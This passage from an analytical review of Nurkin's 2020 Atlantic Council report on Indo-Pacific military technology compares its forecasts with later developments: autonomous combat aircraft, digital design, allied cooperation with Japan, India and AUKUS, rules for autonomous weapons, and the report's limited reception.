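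Perception took the longest to develop. The AI learned to outfly an expert in under a year and flew a real dogfight three years later, but its first intercepts with live sensor data came more than five and a half years after the AlphaDogfight final. The Air Force now has more aircraft for this work. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. James Valpiani, the general who ran the program, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it in the confusion of war.

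### American uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force ordered aircraft before it had answers to those questions. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters, extend the fighters' sensor range and take on some of the most dangerous tasks. Two prototypes, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Both companies had production contracts by June 2026, about two years after the prototype awards, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that Anduril's first Ohio-built jet left the production line in July.

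The software is on a later schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls autonomy "software sold separately". The service put six suppliers under six-year contracts and gave three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) extra money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. It will make separate awards for the second phase after evaluating the suppliers' progress, and plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned standard is supposed to let any supplier's program run on any of the aircraft, and the Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software proves useful to its operators.

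This arrangement makes it easier to replace weak software without replacing the jet. It also means the Air Force has committed to aircraft before knowing how good their main software will be. The Air Force calls them "semi-autonomous", a more modest term than one might expect from the AlphaDogfight result.

In November 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range, both for the first time, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Anduril's jet had completed a live-fire test in July. The General Atomics jet followed with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) says that a validation event was due in December. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to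 fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the jet fired a real missile at a digital target. The shot therefore tested whether the aircraft could release a missile safely from its internal bay, not whether the whole system could destroy a maneuvering enemy.

The Air Force's ambitions have grown faster than this evidence. In June 2026 it spoke of having more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). At that point the drones had not yet joined a large exercise with crewed aircraft. Their first was to be Emerald Flag, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026).

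Large numbers of autonomous machines also require people to write tactics, train crews and decide what to buy. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts. An internal memo of November 30, 2026 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Nurkin had said new capabilities would require this kind of organizational change, which is coming after the first production orders.

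### Australia's loyal wingman

Boeing Australia's aircraft, which Nurkin knew as the Airpower Teaming System, first flew on February 27, 2021, at the Woomera range in South Australia, missing its 2020 target by about two months. Australia later named it the MQ-28A Ghost Bat. It was the first combat aircraft that Australian industry had designed and built in more than half a century, and it flew more than four years before either American CCA.

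Nearly five years later, on December 8, 2025, an MQ-28A fired its first missile, an AIM-120, and destroyed a jet-powered target drone. A crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data. An operator aboard an E-7A, a radar and command aircraft, supervised the MQ-28A and authorized the shot. This is a good example of human-machine teaming, and it was a more complete test than firing at a digital target. But as in the X-62A's first dogfights, the uncrewed jet relied on another aircraft for the target's location.

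| Aircraft | First flight | First live-fire test | Order for operational aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28A (Boeing Australia) | February 2021 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| YFQ-42A (General Atomics) | August 2025 | Late 2026 | June 2026 |
| YFQ-44A (Anduril) | October 2025 | July 2026 | June 2026 |

The day after the test, the Australian government announced about 1.4 billion Australian dollars for the program. This included a contract with Boeing, worth about 754 million, for six operational aircraft and work on a later version with an internal weapons bay. The contract comes to about 126 million per aircraft including the development work, so the price of the aircraft alone is lower. Six aircraft are a small force, and each will remain expensive unless Australia or foreign customers order many more.

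The MQ-28A's slowest step was getting from first flight to first weapon. The airframe was ready quickly, about two years after the concept was publicly unveiled in 2019. Australia spent the following years on further prototypes, sensors and ways for crewed aircraft to direct it. The American programs got from first flight to first weapon faster, although they started later, had larger budgets and could draw on years of earlier autonomy research. Nurkin was right to treat the MQ-28A as a serious project, but its first flight was a poor guide to when it would be ready for combat.

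### The prototype fighter and digital design

Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, revealed the secret fighter prototype from the Next Generation Air Dominance program on September 15, 2020. Nurkin credited the program's speed to digital twins, computer models detailed enough for engineers to test and change a design before anyone builds it. He saw "revolutionary efficiencies" in cost and time and expected the method to let companies adapt designs quickly. Roper similarly hoped the Air Force would buy small batches of new fighters every few years instead of one design for decades.

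The twelve months covered only a small part of the work. In March 2025, when Boeing won the contract for the resulting fighter, the F-47, DARPA disclosed that Boeing and Lockheed Martin had each built an experimental aircraft for the effort. One first flew in 2019 and the other in 2022. The prototype that Roper announced was therefore probably the 2019 aircraft, and the research program behind it began in 2015. An experimental aircraft is built to test technology, so it does not need the full set of weapons and sensors, or the durability, of a fighter that squadrons will fly for decades.

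The F-47 has followed a more traditional path than Roper wanted. Kendall warned in 2022 that each fighter would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2024 the Air Force paused the program to reconsider whether it needed and could afford the design. Boeing's development contract is worth more than 20 billion dollars. In September 2025 General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said that Boeing was building the first aircraft and that it should fly in 2028, eight years after Roper's announcement.

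The longest step was from a flying demonstrator to a combat aircraft. The Air Force took four and a half years just to choose a builder, and much of the delay came from arguments over money and whether the aircraft was needed, which better engineering models can't settle.

Kendall, who had helped start the experimental program in an earlier Pentagon post, expected less from digital design. In May 2023 he called it "over-hyped" and put the savings at around 20 percent of time and cost. That would save $4 billion on a $20 billion program, which is a large improvement but not a revolution. He also thought models were less reliable for designs very different from earlier aircraft, because engineers have less test data to check them against.

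The T-7A, a training jet from Boeing and Saab that was an early showpiece for digital design, has a longer record. Boeing took three years to go from a firm concept to a first flight in December 2016, and said its methods had cut assembly hours by 80 percent and software development time by half. The first aircraft built for the Air Force's test program did not fly until June 2023. The Air Force had wanted the trainer ready for use in 2024, then moved the date to 2027.

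In *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the T-7A's delays. It found problems with the emergency escape system and flight-control software that could take years to fix, and it judged the schedule optimistic. The software problems cast doubt on Boeing's claim about development time. The escape system is a different kind of problem, because engineers must fire real seats with test dummies to learn whether pilots of different sizes would survive. The T-7A shows that large savings in design and assembly can disappear during testing. It does not prove that digital design saved nothing, because no one built the same trainer by older methods for comparison.

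The CCAs are the best recent evidence that combat aircraft can reach production quickly. But they have no cockpit or ejection seat, and neither the Air Force's contract announcement nor The Aviationist's account credits digital twins for their rapid development.

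## The recommendations on allied cooperation, what followed, and the report's reception

Nurkin leaves his policy advice to the last few paragraphs of *The Five Revolutions*. He writes that the United States and its partners have begun to discuss joint work on defense technology and should do more of it. He wants them to develop more technology together, adopt common standards and procedures for electronic warfare and cyber operations, and train together more often, live and in simulators. His executive summary adds cooperation on the ethics and safety of new technology. The main aim is interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces, equipment, and procedures to work together.

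Allies need common procedures for electronic warfare, for example, because a jammer blocks an ally's radio as easily as an enemy's if both use the same frequency. Allied forces have to agree in advance who may jam what, and when. Cyber operations need similar coordination, because two allies who break into the same enemy network without telling each other may expose one another.

Nurkin doesn't give a budget, deadline or responsible body for any of his recommendations, and he doesn't say which partnership should come first. As a result, almost any government in the Quad could claim to be following his advice already.

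Nurkin had been more specific a year earlier. In *A Candle in the Dark*, a proposed American strategy for AI, Nurkin and Rodriguez (2019) wanted the leading democracies to meet every year on technology policy and eventually form a standing alliance. Their model was the National Technology and Industrial Base, which they describe as linking the United States, Britain and Australia (it also includes Canada). They suggested joint work on cheap uncrewed combat aircraft, since the American and Australian loyal wingman projects overlapped. They also noted that some laws make it hard for allies to share data and technology, an obstacle the 2020 recommendations leave out.

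Allied cooperation has had mixed results since 2020. None of the three projects below can be credited to the report. Two were under way before Nurkin published it, and the third grew out of Australia's search for new submarines.

### Tracking objects in space with Japan

The most concrete project Nurkin mentions is between the United States and Japan. Under a 2019 agreement, the two countries planned to link their systems for tracking objects in space by 2023 to share real-time warnings about debris and hostile satellites. Japan's new Space Operations Squadron would run the Japanese side.

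Geography makes this cooperation worthwhile. A ground radar can track a satellite in low orbit only while it passes overhead, and predictions of its position get worse until another sensor picks it up, so more stations shorten the gaps. Each geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a telescope in the continental United States can't observe the ones over East Asia.

Japan began operating its tracking system in March 2023, with a new radar in Yamaguchi Prefecture in western Japan. The Japanese half of the link was ready about on time, although outsiders can't tell from this how much data the two militaries exchange or how fast. The partners have also gone beyond the 2019 plan. In February 2025 Japan launched a navigation satellite carrying an American sensor that watches other objects in geostationary orbit, which lets the United States monitor that orbit over Asia without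 launching a satellite of its own.

The project's narrow scope helped. Both countries wanted the same information, and neither had to hand over a weapon design or give up factory work to get it.

### Developing weapons with India

The United States and India had to negotiate over designs and factory work. They launched the Defense Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI) in 2012 to develop and produce weapons together. Washington removed some of the obstacles. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), India gained license-free access to advanced American dual-use technology in 2018, and an agreement of December 2019 allowed private companies in the two countries to collaborate on defense. Even so, Nurkin wrote in 2020 that "many observers" thought the initiative had not yet delivered the results they had hoped for. He did not say whether he agreed, but he suggested that a new agreement between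 Australia and Japan might be a better example of cooperation.

India was also trying to buy less from abroad. In August 2020 it announced a ban on importing 101 kinds of equipment, to take effect in stages up to 2024. Its defense research organization, DRDO, soon listed 108 systems and components for Indian industry to develop. Nurkin noted that the ban left room for projects under the DTTI.

The ban did make partnership harder, however. An American company that wants Indian business now has more reason to move production to India, and India will also want the know-how, which the company may not want to share and often can't export without US government approval. By October 2023, India had issued four more lists, bringing the total to 509 items.

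The DTTI's clearest result came in July 2021, when the two governments agreed to develop a drone that an aircraft can launch in flight. The U.S. Air Force's *India and US sign Project Agreement for Air-Launched Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2021) called this a significant step. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL to collaborate with India on air-launched UAVs* describes it as the first agreement of its kind under the initiative, then nine years old, and values it at $22.3 million over seven years. *Repairing the Breach*, a study for the Center for a New American Security by Curtis, Martyn and Gupta (2026), puts India's arms deals with the United States since 2008 at about $24 billion, more than a thousand times the value of the drone agreement.

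*Another round, no results*, an article on the Indian news site The Wire, reports that the DTTI's seven working groups faded without results. Its unnamed sources blame indecision in India and a paternalistic American habit of offering low-grade technology. In January 2023 the two governments effectively replaced the DTTI with the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology. Under it they launched INDUS-X, which the U.S. Department of Defense describes as a way to bring together companies, investors and universities from both countries. In 2025 they started another initiative, TRUST, to pursue the same priorities.

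India and the United States have made more progress in training together than in developing technology together, both of which Nurkin recommended. In a separate article, The Wire argues that the DTTI and its successors have given the Indian military nothing of significant operational value. Curtis and colleagues are more positive, but most of their evidence concerns other kinds of cooperation. India exercises with the United States more than with any other country, and in October 2025 the two governments renewed their ten-year defense framework. The study's best evidence of joint production is a memorandum between General Electric and India's state-owned aircraft maker to build F414 jet engines in India.

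Politics can also interrupt cooperation that is going well. In August 2025 President Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on Indian exports, and talks on six more P-8I maritime patrol aircraft stopped. India confirmed the purchase only after an interim trade deal in February 2026. That month it also approved a $1.1 billion purchase of Russian air-defense missiles.

Advice on cooperating with India depends on knowing what India wants, and part of Nurkin's evidence on this is weak. His account of India's security concerns draws on a national security strategy that the Congress Party published in March 2019. Nurkin names the party but doesn't mention that it was in opposition, so a foreign reader could easily mistake the strategy for official policy. The strategy emphasized the contested borders with Pakistan and China, extremism, and internal security. Its main discussion of disruptive technology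 covered the jobs that AI and robots might eliminate and the inequality they might cause.

India's armed forces had other interests. Nurkin reports elsewhere that in August 2020 the Indian Army commissioned a study of drone swarms, directed-energy weapons and long-range hypersonic systems. He also quotes the armed forces' 2017 joint doctrine, so the party paper is not his only source. But anyone who relied on his summary of the party paper would underestimate how much India's military wanted the technologies he hoped the Quad would develop together.

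### AUKUS and other partnerships

AUKUS, the pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, comes closest to what Nurkin recommended. It is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its technology part, called Pillar II, covers AI and autonomy, quantum technology, undersea systems, hypersonic weapons, cyber capabilities and electronic warfare. These include both fields for which Nurkin wanted common standards. Japan and India, the other two members of the Quad, do not belong to the pact, although the AUKUS countries said in April 2024 that they were considering work with Japan on Pillar II.

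In April 2023 the three countries jointly tested AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles in England. The machines searched for military targets as a group, and the teams exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. If one country's software can run on another's drone, the two forces can do much more together than if they only share a radio channel. A later trial in South Australia was harder because organizers subjected robotic vehicles to electronic attack.

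The partners have also dealt with the legal obstacle that Nurkin and Rodriguez identified in 2019. Since September 2024 the United States has let approved companies in the three countries trade most defense technology without individual export licenses, with a list of exceptions. In November 2024 the partners agreed to pool $252 million for up to six hypersonic flight-test campaigns by 2028. Outsiders can judge whether this agreement succeeds because it has a budget and a deadline, which Nurkin's recommendations lack.

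Some found the pace of cooperation too slow. In *Making AUKUS work*, a March 2025 Atlantic Council brief, Elliot Silverberg, Jacob Sharpe and Rob Murray argue for an Indo-Pacific defense innovation consortium. The Pentagon reviewed the whole pact between June and December 2025 and kept it. By the start of 2026, Pillar II had produced trials, easier trade and shared test programs, but the three countries had not yet put a major jointly developed weapon into service.

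That is still more than the DTTI achieved in a similar period. The AUKUS countries were old allies that already shared intelligence, whereas India is not a treaty ally of the United States, and its Russian weapons give Washington a reason to be careful about sharing sensitive designs.

Cooperation between Australia and Japan, which Nurkin had thought more promising than the DTTI, has since grown. In January 2024 the two countries began joint research on communications for undersea robots. In August 2025 Australia chose an upgraded version of Japan's Mogami-class frigate, and Japanese yards will build the first three ships. Australia is mostly buying a Japanese design, so the frigate program isn't fully joint development, but operating closely related ships will make it easier for the two navies to share parts, training and procedures.

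### Ethics, safety and human control of weapons

Nurkin mentions ethics and safety twice in his conclusions, each time as one item in a list. He doesn't say which technologies raise ethical problems, what the allies should agree on, or where they might differ. He also doesn't discuss human control of weapons, although he writes about drone swarms, AI-flown fighters and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they have a target to attack.

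This is also a gap in his case for interoperability. Suppose one country requires a person to approve every strike, while its ally lets a drone swarm choose targets within an area a commander has marked out. Even with common radio standards, the two countries could not safely combine their drones until they had settled whose rule applied.

Nurkin was the lead author of *A Candle in the Dark*, which covers the subject at length. He and Rodriguez call autonomous weapons the most debated military use of AI because removing people from lethal decisions raises ethical concerns. One of their examples is ATLAS, a US Army project to help ground vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. AI would speed up the observe and orient steps of Boyd's loop, leaving people more time to decide whether to fire. After objections from industry, the Army reissued its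 call for ideas in March 2019 with added language on human control.

Nurkin and Rodriguez also write that US policy, set out in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires a human "in or on the loop" for all weapons, and that any weapon without one must go through a senior-level review. This makes the policy sound stricter than it is. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon kept that wording when it updated the directive in 2023.

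For international rules, they favored a limited deal that would regulate some military uses of AI without banning them all. Their model was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which they described as a ban on weapons in space. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but puts few limits on conventional weapons. It is a good precedent for a partial agreement, but it also shows how much such an agreement can leave out, since India's 2019 missile shot against its own satellite did not violate it.

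A limited deal would also need the cooperation of countries that Nurkin and Rodriguez did not trust. They expected America's main competitors to be held back more by "the limits of human imagination than human ethics". They also noted that at UN talks in September 2018 the United States joined Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia in calling a ban on fully autonomous weapons premature.

Nurkin returned to the subject briefly in a January 2021 podcast. The Atlantic Council's *Nurkin discusses the Five Revolutions on Armada International podcast* (2021) quotes him as saying that "some agreement around how [emerging technologies] are supposed to be used" could help to counter worse uses of them. This is a reason for cooperating on ethics, which the 2020 report does not give, but the quoted remark does not specify who should make the agreement. Rules among the Quad countries would make joint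 operations easier but would not bind China.

Even the Quad has not agreed on common rules for military AI. In February 2023 the United States issued a nonbinding declaration on the subject. One provision is that forces should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Australia and Japan endorsed the declaration, but India had not by late 2024. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft the rules but left open whether they would be legally binding.

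### Reception

The Atlantic Council launched the report at an online event on December 1, 2020. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the keynote. According to Siegel, he praised the report's regional focus and said that without its alliances the United States "would be incredibly challenged to operate". He also wanted international cooperation in the defense industry to match the scale of the threats. This supports Nurkin's main recommendation but doesn't make it more specific.

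Cartwright sat on the Atlantic Council's board, so he was not an outside judge. Pellegrini, the Thales executive who helped to open the event, was also on the board. Nurkin had interviewed Jon Grevatt, who spoke on the panel, for the report that October. He had also interviewed Thomas Withington for it that month. Withington hosted the podcast, a series on electronic warfare from the trade magazine *Armada International*. These ties don't make their opinions wrong, but the report relied on Withington for much of its material on electronic warfare, so his interest in it is weak evidence of how a stranger would judge it.

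The only independent assessment is Heinz-Dieter Jopp's short review in the German journal *SIRIUS*. Jopp found Nurkin's ideas "very helpful", especially because they direct attention to the region he expects to shape the balance of power until the middle of the century. The section on manufacturing and supply chains interested him most. But he objected to the word "revolution", arguing that new military technologies take years or decades to develop and that opponents limit their effect with countermeasures or new tactics. He cited the 2020 drone war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which the media had called revolutionary and he considered evolutionary.

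Jopp and Nurkin use the word differently. Jopp is mainly concerned with how a technology develops, while Nurkin means a step-change in what a force can do. Slow development can lead to a step-change, so on this point Jopp's objection does not refute Nurkin's claim. A navy might work on undersea sensors for fifteen years and then, once it has enough of them, be able to follow submarines it could never find before.

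His argument about countermeasures is more damaging. If an opponent learns to build quieter submarines or jam the sensors, the navy may lose most of what it gained. Nurkin rarely asks how long an advantage would last once an opponent responded.

Jopp allows one exception, writing that these changes are revolutionary for a country that has failed for years to do research and bring in new systems. By this standard, the same technology could be revolutionary for one country and routine progress for another. That suits Nurkin's subject fairly well, since the Indo-Pacific's armed forces started from very different levels. Jopp puts India furthest behind and says that, in Nurkin's view, it had bought almost all its military equipment instead of developing its own. Nurkin is more careful, calling India one of the world's largest arms importers but also describing Indian weapons such as its missile-launched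 torpedo.

Beyond this review and the podcast, the report has left little public trace. An author note from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) lists it among Nurkin's recent publications, but that shows only that he continued to cite it himself. Ordinary web searches can miss citations in subscription journals and can't find internal government papers, so officials and analysts may have used the framework more than the public record suggests.
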